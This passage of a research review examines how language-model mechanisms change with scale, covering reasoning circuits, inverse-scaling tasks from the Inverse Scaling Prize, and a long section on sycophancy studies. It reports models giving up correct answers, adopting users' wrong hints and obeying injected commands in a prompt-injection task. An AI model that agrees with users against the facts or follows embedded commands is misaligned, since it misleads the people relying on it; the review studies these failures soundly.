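In Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, the signal appeared earlier, a little over 40% of the way through, and the most important heads only passed it on. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the computation over many components. That fits Gemma, whose top two heads restored 8% and 7%, but Llama's restored 23% and 9%, similar to the 22% and 13% in Qwen2.5-7B. The timing is also uncertain because Bhardia and colleagues judged it from two-dimensional projections of the activations, which Wong and colleagues note can understate how separable two groups are.

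Llama and Gemma are also the two largest models in the comparison, so either size or family could explain the difference. Family seems more likely, because *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that models from different families achieve the same abilities through different mechanisms even when they all have about a billion parameters.

### Syllogisms and the smallest models

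The syllogism "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" should end with C. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found that GPT-2 medium reaches this answer by correcting a mistake. Early heads match "A are" to the first premise and make B more likely. Induction heads detect that B has appeared twice, another head suppresses B, and later heads carry C to the end of the sentence.

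When the researchers replaced the letters with real words, disabling this circuit still hurt performance. But the circuit was sufficient only if the premises were true. With false premises, such as "All people are blond", heads outside the circuit also affected the answer.

The larger GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern of suppression, although more heads seemed to be involved. Results from Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B were also compatible with this pattern. Two Qwen2.5 models suppressed B too, but at the end of the prompt instead of at the position of C. Only Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M showed no stable pattern.

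That isn't evidence that the mechanism changes with size, because the two smallest models can't do the task. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as correct if C was more probable than B, so guessing would score 50%. Pythia-70M scored 19% on syllogisms with letters. Pythia-160M scored 0%, so it always preferred B. The early heads would produce this result if nothing corrected them, though the erratic activations make this explanation hard to confirm.

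Pythia-1B is more puzzling because it scored only 30%, while the smaller Pythia-410M scored 99%, yet the researchers found compatible patterns in both. As with flipped labels, similar parts can lead to different answers if their relative strength differs. A researcher who finds the suppression mechanism in a larger model would still need to measure whether it is strong enough to change the answer.

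### Similar early processing, different late processing

Matching circuits one at a time is slow, so some researchers compare whole layers instead. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this for 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They put each model's activations in a table with one row per problem and subtracted the average of each column. If X and Y are the tables for two models, their similarity is

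‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two models arrange the problems in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a linear classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that explanations of how models process their input should transfer between models, but explanations of late reasoning probably won't.

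Neither the agreement in early layers nor the divergence in late layers is secure. Pairs of untrained models had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the early agreement may come from the transformer architecture rather than training. Another comparison in the paper gives a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the late-layer score of 0.274. The scores also mix differences in size with differences in model family, and two models can arrange problems similarly without using the same algorithm to process them.

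Usama and Chang's ablations appear to contradict Venkatesh on attention design, but the contradiction depends on two misclassified models. Disabling a single head changed up to 63% of answers in models classed as having separate keys and values for each head, but at most 20% in models classed as sharing them. The first group includes two Qwen2.5 models, which share keys and values. Moving them to the second group gives that group a range of 20% to 63%, and the contrast disappears.

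### Easy tasks may favour stability

The most stable computations in these studies are simple operations on the text of the prompt, such as detecting that a token has occurred before, suppressing it, or copying a different one. The indirect-object and syllogism circuits both combine these operations in more than one model family. The function of a component recurs across models, while its position and strength vary. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly finds support for circuits and attention patterns that recur across models, but only fragile evidence that models' internal representations converge on a common form.

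The choice of tasks probably accounts for some of this stability. To compare sizes, researchers need tasks that small models can do, and those tasks may have few workable solutions. One of Usama and Chang's results fits this idea. Models were more alike on mathematics problems that most of them solved (0.89) than on those that most of them failed (0.76), though the reverse was true for science and truthfulness. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may show different trends.

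These circuit comparisons also cover a narrow range of sizes, and none within a single model family goes beyond 7 billion parameters. Chinchilla is ten times larger, but its smaller versions can't do the multiple-choice task, so they have no circuit for it to compare. It is therefore an extrapolation to say that even the simple circuits persist in frontier models. For abilities that only large models have, there may be no small-model circuit to extrapolate from.

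## Why do larger models do worse on some tasks?

The circuit comparisons mostly used tasks on which larger models do at least as well as small ones. On some other tasks, accuracy falls as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. A falling score suggests that larger models work differently, but it doesn't show how. The larger model might have lost an ability, or gained one that gets in the way. The small model might also have scored well without doing the task.

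The best-known examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). Each entry contained at least 300 questions and evidence that larger GPT-3 models answered them worse than smaller ones. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. They also had paid workers answer a sample of each winning task, because an entrant could have made larger models appear to do worse by marking right answers as wrong. The workers agreed with at least 98% of the entrants' answers on every task.

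The contest drew 99 entries, and eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each. No entry won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, partly because many entrants hadn't shown that the failures would matter in real use.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then tested four PaLM models on the winning tasks. The largest had more than four times the training compute of any model in the contest. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. The exception is Prompt Injection, which is scored by loss, so lower is better.

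| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistake | Strong prior | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quote with a different word | Strong prior | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Strong prior | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
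| Prompt Injection (loss) | Copy a sentence that contains a command, without obeying it | Strong prior | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Modus Tollens | Judge whether a logical argument is valid | Unwanted imitation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Distractor task | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Distractor task | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
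| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Distractor task | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Spurious few-shot | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation without copying the latest example's answer | Spurious few-shot | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |

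### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues attribute larger models' worse results on the strong-prior tasks to a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in pretraining. In Redefine, for example, a model might have to give the first digit of π after the prompt redefines π as 462. The right answer is 4, but the usual meaning gives 3. PaLM's accuracy fell from 71.5% in the smallest model to 44.1% in the largest. They propose that larger models rely more on what they have memorised and less on the prompt.

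In unwanted imitation, a model reproduces people's mistakes from its training text. A model that predicts text better may also reproduce those mistakes better. A typical question in the Modus Tollens task gives the premises that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he has no dog, then asks whether it follows that he has no pet. It does, but people often get this kind of argument wrong. The 1-billion-parameter PaLM scored 100% on the task and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0%. However, McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answer to every question is "Yes". A model that always outputs "Yes" gets a perfect score without doing any logic, so a researcher who studied the smallest model's internals might find only what makes it output "Yes".

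A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. One NeQA question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A model that can classify a beagle but doesn't account for the "not" does the easier task and chooses "dog". PaLM's accuracy on NeQA fell from 46.3% at 8 billion parameters to 29.0% at 62 billion. The same mistake occurs on ordinary benchmarks. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an exam question about where heat doesn't flow from. Small models assigned high confidence to the answer that would be right without "doesn't", and the least confidence to the correct one.

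In the spurious few-shot tasks, the demonstrations are correct but also fit a wrong rule. Each Hindsight Neglect prompt shows ten bets, where every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The last question might then describe a bet that won despite a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. A model that has learned to judge bets by their outcome will call taking this bet a good decision. PaLM's accuracy on this task fell from 46.7% at its smallest size to 20.0% at the next size up.

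All four causes are hypotheses that McKenzie and colleagues inferred from the prompts and scores, without intervening inside any model. Wei, Kim and colleagues instead describe all 11 tasks as distractor tasks. They say the distractor in Redefine is to use the symbol's common meaning. We can't tell from the scores which description is better.

Pattern Match Suppression is the task where a known mechanism comes closest to explaining the failure. The model is asked to produce a sequence that alternates between two symbols but ends unexpectedly, and an induction head would continue the alternation. As Anthropic's models trained, their accuracy on this task dropped sharply at about a billion tokens, except in the smallest model, where it dropped later. Induction heads forming could cause such an abrupt drop, but the contest's organisers did not test this by disabling any heads.

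### Two processes can produce a U-shaped trend

Wei, Kim and colleagues count only four of the 11 tasks as inverse scaling when they include the largest PaLM model. They class six as U-shaped, meaning accuracy falls and then recovers. On the remaining task, Repetitive Algebra, accuracy improved at every step up in model size. They speculate that small models can do neither the distractor task nor the true task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and large models can do the true task.

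A simple formula shows how this would work. Let d be the chance that a model solves the distractor task on a given question, and t the chance that it solves the true one. If it solves the true task, it answers correctly. If it solves only the distractor, it answers wrongly, and if it solves neither, it guesses between two options. Then

accuracy = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2.

| Model | d | t | Accuracy |
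|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0 | 10% |
| Large | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |

A straight line through the first two models' scores falls by 40 points per step and would put the large model at −30%. Anyone extrapolating would expect the large model to score near zero, but it scores 90%. Neither ability got worse in this example, so accuracy can fall without the model losing a mechanism.

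Hindsight Neglect is the best match among the real tasks, with scores of 46.7%, 20.0%, 44.8% and 88.3%. But accuracy alone can't identify the process behind the third score, because two very different settings both give about 45%. If t is 0 and d is 0.1, the 62-billion-parameter model is mostly guessing, like the smallest one. If t is 0.45 and d is 1, it has learned to do the true task on nearly half the questions and does the distractor task on the rest. Wei, Kim and colleagues note that testing the distractor task separately would be an imperfect check, because the two tasks could affect each other.

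The formula fits Resisting Correction less well. The smallest model scored 92.6%, which requires t to be at least 0.85. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8%, so its t is at most 0.73. Exact copying was therefore less reliable in the larger model. That model could still copy, since it scored 90.9% when the prompt included one more worked problem. This looks more like a change in the relative strength of two processes than the appearance of a new one.

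The recoveries are also weaker than "U-shaped" suggests. The largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. On every task except NeQA, accuracy first fell between the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models. The smaller of these two had trained on 40 billion tokens and the larger on 780 billion, so the fall may come from more training text as well as more parameters.

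Trends can also reverse in the other direction. On the contest's Prompt Injection task, models improved up to a certain amount of training compute and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models did worse because they had become better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore.

Whether a model of a given size fails can depend on the prompt. Wei, Kim and colleagues gave PaLM one solved Modus Tollens problem, with or without the reasoning written out. The 8-billion-parameter model still scored 0% when the example left out the reasoning, but scored 99.4% when it was included. On NeQA, adding the reasoning raised the largest model's score from 61.7% to 89.0%. So an explanation of how a model of a given size does these tasks would also need to specify the prompt.

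### Memorised text and flipped labels

The strong-prior explanation seems to conflict with the flipped-label experiments, in which larger models more often went against the usual meanings of words. The choice of model family can't explain the conflict, because both sets of experiments included PaLM.

Part of the conflict comes from the 1-billion-parameter PaLM, which was not in the flipped-label experiment. From 8 to 540 billion parameters, the range that both experiments covered, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 82.7% on Resisting Correction and from 33.5% to 40.2% on Memo Trap. The loss on Prompt Injection was about the same at 540 billion parameters as at 8 billion. Performance worsened steadily only on Redefine.

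Redefine also gives the model much less evidence than the flipped-label prompts did. It states the new meaning once and shows no examples, whereas a flipped-label prompt had 32 demonstrations for a two-label task. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one worked example, the largest model's score rose from 44.1% to 69.1%, and the four sizes came within five points of each other. But McKenzie and colleagues found that although examples helped DeepMind's Gopher models on Redefine and Anthropic's base models on Memo Trap, larger models still did worse than smaller ones.

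Gao and Gao's measurements show how the same parts could produce both trends. In their smallest Qwen3 model, the demonstrations contributed 1.07 nats and word meaning contributed 1.10. In the largest, the figures were 3.90 and 2.85. If a different prompt had half as much effect against the usual meaning, the margin would be about −0.6 nats in the small model and −0.9 in the large one, so the larger model would keep to the usual meaning more strongly. With these figures, the trend changes direction when the prompt has about 62% of its full effect.

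On this account, larger models would respond more strongly to both memory and the prompt, and the strength of the evidence in the prompt would determine which has more influence on the answer. This is only a possible explanation, because Gao and Gao did not measure these effects on prompts like those in Redefine.

### The prize tasks in newer models

GPT-4 did well on several of the tasks. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then reached 100% in GPT-4. But on Memo Trap, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

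Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, reran nine of the 11 tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. When they lengthened the reasoning, accuracy mostly stayed flat or rose. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on the two spurious few-shot tasks. Memo Trap was a partial exception, since Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. Newer models have therefore overcome several of the original failures. The rerun can't show whether the trend with size has changed, because it did not compare model sizes within a family.

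Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on some tasks that Gema and colleagues designed. In one, models had to predict students' grades from their habits, and hours spent studying were the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions correlated less with study hours and more with sleep and stress. Showing the model other students' grades largely corrected this. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so what its answers depend on can change without a change in size. However, these correlations between inputs and outputs don't identify the internal process.

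### Do large models fail because they write too much?

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 mathematics, science, reading and common-sense questions. On 115 questions, models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 points. Hakim attributes this to the large models' longer answers, in which errors can build up.

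That gap is hard to interpret because Hakim used the same answers to select the 115 questions and to measure the gap. A question qualified if the small models' average score was more than 5 points above the large models', so every gap had to favour the small models. Suppose that 10 small and 11 large models, the numbers Hakim gives, all had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. By luck alone, about 45% of the questions would qualify, and the small models would lead on those by about 18 points. Far fewer actually qualified, because large models are better on most questions, but luck probably still accounts for part of the 28.4 points. Choosing the questions with one group of models and measuring the gap with another would show how much. The paper also lists only four models with at least 70 billion parameters, not 11.

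To test the explanation, Hakim asked three small and four large models for brief answers to the same 115 questions. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The gap narrowed from 44.2 to 14.8 points, but the small models still did better overall. The large models overtook them on two of the five benchmarks, which together supplied 24 of the 115 questions. On BoolQ, a reading test, the gap grew slightly. Hakim chose the large models partly because they seemed especially prone to the problem, and calls the measured improvement an upper bound.

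The brief prompt may have raised scores for reasons other than brevity. Hakim had selected questions on which large models did badly with the original prompt, so almost any new prompt that changed some of their answers would tend to raise their scores. The brief prompt also asked for the letter of the answer on multiple-choice questions, which the original did not. The scoring program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a clear answer, so a long response could be marked wrong even if its content was right. Hakim could separate these explanations by testing a prompt that asked for the letter but not for brevity, especially on all 1,485 questions.

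If brevity does help, the larger models can already answer many of these questions, and the change with size is in how much they write by default. Hakim suggests that this comes from post-training, in which human raters may reward thorough answers, but the paper contains no experiment on that.

### Larger models that see less well

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, found inverse scaling in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 19 models from four families, comparing smaller models with larger ones from the same family. They counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model got at least five more questions right than the larger one in a category with at least 20 questions. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. They too selected the cases from the data used to measure them, but they acknowledge this and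 treat their significance tests as exploratory.

Most of the cases look like local irregularities rather than a steady decline as models grow. In the three families with more than two models, the smallest model beat the largest by at least five questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Some cases involve models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time, so their total size can be misleading. Leaving those models out reduced the number of cases to 193.

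Inverse scaling is harder to attribute to luck when it recurs across model families. Thirteen categories showed it in at least three of the four families, and one test of spatial reasoning across several images showed it in all four. On that test, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beat the 32-billion-parameter version by 22.6 points.

Saxena and colleagues also asked both models in each pair to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero, but 96 of the 375 cases remained. Selection may explain some of that fall, because the smaller models were selected for doing well with the first prompt, and in 251 cases their accuracy dropped with the step-by-step prompt. The models in a family can also differ in how they encode images and in their training data, so the researchers don't attribute the failures to parameter count and don't settle on a mechanism.

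## Does sycophancy grow with model size?

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated view because the user holds it. Its reputation for getting worse as models grow dates from a 2022 experiment on questions of opinion. Later experiments reproduced the result in one model family but not in another, and on factual questions larger models tend to be less sycophantic.

### The 2022 result and two attempts to repeat it

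Perez and colleagues reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that sycophancy increased with model size. They used language models to write test questions about politics, philosophy and research on natural language processing. In each, a user gives personal details that reveal a view, then asks a multiple-choice question with no agreed answer. The prompt ends with the start of the assistant's reply, such as "I believe the best answer is", and the model fills in an option. A model that ignores the user's details should match the user's view about as often as chance. Among Anthropic's models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, larger ones matched it more often.

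Perez and colleagues found similar levels of sycophancy after any number of steps of learning from human feedback, including zero. In this kind of training, people compare pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Many researchers blame this training for sycophancy, because people may prefer responses that agree with them. Perez and colleagues suggested that models learn sycophancy in pretraining, since people on discussion sites often talk to others who share their views.

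In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues put the same three sets of questions to Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8 points between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0 points at 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, more than the nearly eightfold increase in size did. When the prompt left out the user's opinions, the models did not favour the answers that matched those opinions.

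Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason for larger models to be more sycophantic, but they suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. A user who claims to be conservative hasn't said which answer they would choose on a particular policy, so the model has to infer it. A small model that can't do this will score near chance even if it is strongly inclined to agree. The rise with size might then come from a better understanding of the user, much as a new ability lowers scores on the distractor tasks among the prize entries. A simple check would be to ask each model which option the user would choose.

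Sycophancy didn't grow with size in OpenAI's base models. In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the language-research questions on them, and at every size they agreed with the user close to 50% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly tended to agree with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) lists this result among several conflicting findings on whether base models are more or less sycophantic than the assistants built from them.

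Details of the test explain little of the difference. The rerun at first left out the phrase "I believe the best answer is", but adding it only raised one base model's score from 53.7% to 56.7% and slightly lowered another's. The rerun also averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while the 2022 paper counted how often that answer was the more likely one. Switching the rerun to counting gave very similar results.

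Another suggestion was that Anthropic's model with zero steps of human-feedback training had already been fine-tuned in a different way. In earlier work, Anthropic had fine-tuned models to behave as if their prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. That training would have taught the model how such an assistant talks, so its agreement would be less surprising. Ethan Perez, the paper's lead author, replied that the models had not had this training.

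The PaLM results also make it less likely that the trend was peculiar to Anthropic's models. Differences in pretraining text remain a possible explanation. A base model continues a dialogue in whatever way its training text makes likely, and people agree with each other on some websites and argue on others. Two families of base models trained on different text could therefore respond differently to the same prompt, and larger models might reproduce either pattern more faithfully.

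### Questions with a right answer

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 post-trained models on about 42,000 factual questions, with and without an answer suggested by the user. It measured how often a wrong suggestion made a model incorrectly answer a question it had got right on its own. This rate fell as models got larger, although wrong suggestions lowered every model's accuracy. Larger models were no better at recovering from their own mistakes when the user also suggested a wrong answer.

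The wording of the suggestion mattered a lot. When the prompt was worded "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", wrong suggestions lowered average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Claims about the user's expertise had little effect.

Knowledge may protect larger models from sycophancy on factual questions, while opinion questions have no right answer for them to know. But knowing the right answer isn't enough on its own. Wei and colleagues showed the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them, but when the user claimed to agree with the sum, models of every size tended to accept it. So changes in training since 2023 probably partly explain why newer models look more resistant. Even at the time, Wei and colleagues saw no significant sycophancy from ChatGPT and Google's Bard in preliminary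 tests.

A falling rate of changed answers also doesn't show that users influence larger models less. Yao and colleagues separate two things that the rate mixes together. A model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead:

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it.

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Suppose a user's suggestion has the same push, 1.5 nats, in two models. Before the suggestion, one gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the suggested answer 25%, a lead of 0.69 nats, so it switches. The other gives them 90% and 2%, a lead of 3.8 nats, so it keeps its answer.

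This could reconcile the trends. Larger models have learned more facts, so they probably have larger leads on factual questions and could change fewer answers even if the push stayed the same or grew. On the opinion questions, the PaLM models had no preference against the user's view, so even a small increase in the push would raise their sycophancy scores. Sycophancy could then rise with size on opinions and fall on facts without any new component, much as the balance between demonstrations and word meaning shifted in the Qwen3 models. But Yao and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so testing the idea would require measuring lead and push at several sizes in one family, on both kinds of question.

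Other kinds of test show no single trend. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.96) between size and sycophancy among small models that answer questions about images. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) finds that most models of this type became more sycophantic with size but less swayed by authority. Its measure of sycophancy may also include cases in which trick questions confused the model.

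Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested nine models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on personal advice, moral judgements and unsupported claims. They wrote eight versions of each prompt, with the user sounding, for example, confident, distressed or eager for reassurance, and measured how often a model's response changed between sycophantic and not. Some models were sycophantic whatever the wording, while others were only moderately sycophantic with neutral wording but changed more when it varied. The models came from several families, so size alone may not explain these differences. Low sensitivity to wording also doesn't show that a model is independent, because a model that is sycophantic in m of the eight versions scores m(8 − m)/28, which is zero if it is always sycophantic or never is.

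### When the stronger model gives in more

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) describes a factual test on which the more capable model followed misleading hints more often. On 100 hard mathematics problems, each with such a hint, GPT-5.1 adopted the hint's wrong answer 8 times and GPT-3.5 never did. GPT-5.1 was still far more accurate, with 76% correct against 43%. Chang argues that rationalising a wrong hint takes skill, because the model has to construct a plausible path from its working to the suggested number.

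The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the explanation is untested. On an easier set of 500 problems, GPT-3.5 gave in to a wrong hint 68% of the time when it answered directly, compared with 44% for GPT-4o, and 87% of the time when it used one style of step-by-step reasoning. Any inability of GPT-3.5 to rationalise a wrong hint would therefore have to be specific to hard problems. The instructions also differed between these tests, which may account for some of the contrast.

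A model might adopt a user's hint without rationalising it. Chang describes cases in which a model's reasoning disputes the hint but its final answer adopts it anyway. Reading the working in GPT-5.1's eight failures would show whether it argued for the hint or just repeated the hinted number. The comparison is also between two generations of models with different training, so it is evidence about capability more than about size.

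### What human feedback adds

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause of sycophancy in human preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic, had GPT-4 describe how each pair differed on 23 features, and fitted a model to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that probability.

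Training on such preferences could therefore make a model more or less sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues sampled several responses and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest, two forms of sycophancy decreased. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some forms increased. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, which suggests that earlier training contributed too.

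Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising for a reward increases agreement with a false claim. Let p be the probability that the model agrees before this training, r the reward for a response, and β how hard the training optimises for reward. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses and m₀ the same average over correcting ones. Then

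change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Training increases agreement if m₁ is larger than m₀, but the factor p(1 − p) means that the effect nearly disappears if the model is already confident. If m₁ is twice m₀, training raises p from 50% to 67%, but from 2% to only 4%. This might be another reason why opinions and facts show different trends. A larger model is confident about more facts, so biased feedback changes its factual answers less, whereas a political question has no factual answer for the model to be confident about. This application of the formula is speculative because Shapira and colleagues did not compare model sizes.

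To see how common the bias is, the researchers took a set of factual questions in which the user was mistaken. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest.

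Human feedback is therefore one source of sycophancy, but recent studies disagree about how important it is. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open models through training and found that sycophancy was usually well established before preference training began. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy grew with the number of preference examples. Matching the released checkpoint's level of sycophancy took at least 75,000 examples, less than 30% of the dataset, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the data.

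Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured 741 checkpoints from 30 open models. They gave each checkpoint a moral dilemma with a verdict already filled in, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement initially raised the chance of abandoning the verdict by 24 percentage points more than the neutral remark did. Within 2,000 steps of instruction-style data being introduced late in pretraining, this gap rose to 59 points with no change in the model's size. Across the models, post-training shifted the effect by a median of 11 points, up in some and down in others.

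A "base model" may therefore have seen plenty of instruction-style text, which makes comparisons between base models from different companies hard to interpret.

### Is there one mechanism behind the label?

The behaviours that researchers call sycophancy seem to arise at different stages of training. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and shifted further if that person was a professor than if the source was unreliable. But base models mostly kept an answer they had already given when a user objected without naming an alternative. Every post-trained model gave up its answer more often than its base model did. Huang and Cai found that most of their models already gave way before post-training, but the researchers had supplied the original verdicts. A model may give up a verdict it would not have given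 itself more readily than an answer it worked out.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes repeating a user's false claim from agreeing with a true one and from flattering the user, and argues that these behaviours don't form a single functional unit. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found it harder to separate false agreement from agreement in general. Steering a model along one direction in its activations reduced sycophancy, but that direction represented agreement of any kind. In neutrally worded prompts, steering also reduced correct agreement on hard facts by 30%. Without steering, the rate of sycophantic agreement was 93% in casual prompts and 5% in neutral ones.

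The most specific internal evidence comes from *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), which looked for individual neurons, the units that make up an MLP block, involved in sycophancy. The test used 30 questions that Qwen3.5-2B had answered correctly before a user challenged the answer. Disabling 20 neurons reduced the share of questions on which the model gave in from 36.7% to zero.

These neurons also help the model correct its users. When the user's question contained a false claim, disabling ten of them lowered the rate at which the model corrected it from 51.5% to zero across 200 prompts. Doubling their activity raised the rate to 88%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model second-guess what it has just read. Second-guessing leads the model to correct a user's mistake, but also to back down after giving the right answer. Someone who knew only the multi-turn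 result might remove them as sycophancy neurons, and the model would then stop correcting its users.

Liu and colleagues also compared five Qwen models. They measured resistance to false claims by how much more likely a model was to begin its answer with "No" than with "Yes", and calculated how much the last layer contributes to that choice compared with the earlier layers.

| Model | Resistance | Last layer relative to earlier layers |
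|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2.59 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.42 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.09 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.72 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.34 | 0.23 |

They conclude that resistance rises with size, while the internal pathway depends on the post-training recipe. Resistance rose with size in both pairs of models from the same generation. But the two 4-billion-parameter models differ in resistance by 6.67, more than the models in either of those pairs do, so generation matters at least as much as size over this range. The evidence about the pathway is weaker. The largest difference in the last column is between the two Qwen2.5 models, which are from the same generation. The pathway clearly doesn't change steadily with size, but these figures don't show that the recipe determines it.

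In models that reason before answering, agreement with the user can also develop during the reasoning. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four such models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before each sentence of reasoning and 20 from just after, to see whether the sentence made the wrong answer more likely. Agreement built up gradually in all four models. Classifiers distinguished sentences that led to sycophancy from those that led to the right answer with 74% to 85% accuracy. Sycophantic sentences had a more distinctive internal signature than correct ones, by 13.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 3 to 6 points in the others. Classifiers don't show which signals the models use, but this difference is a reason not to assume that a signature found in one model will carry over to another.

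### What a small-model account would get wrong

Judging from Qwen3.5-2B alone, about 20 neurons would seem to control whether a model gives in when challenged. But when Liu and colleagues disabled 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, it still gave in on 16.7% of the questions, down from 60%, so the larger model's behaviour seems to depend on more components. Before the neurons were disabled, the larger model also gave in more often than the smaller one, even though it scored much higher on resistance to false claims in questions. Resistance to such claims therefore doesn't predict whether a model will defend its own answer.

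Testing a remedy for sycophancy only on a small model can also hide the fact that it works in larger ones. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. The larger models then rejected nearly all the false sums even when the user endorsed them, but the 8-billion-parameter model began to accept every one. They suspect that the smaller model could not tell true claims from false ones to begin with, so it couldn't learn to ignore the user's opinion.

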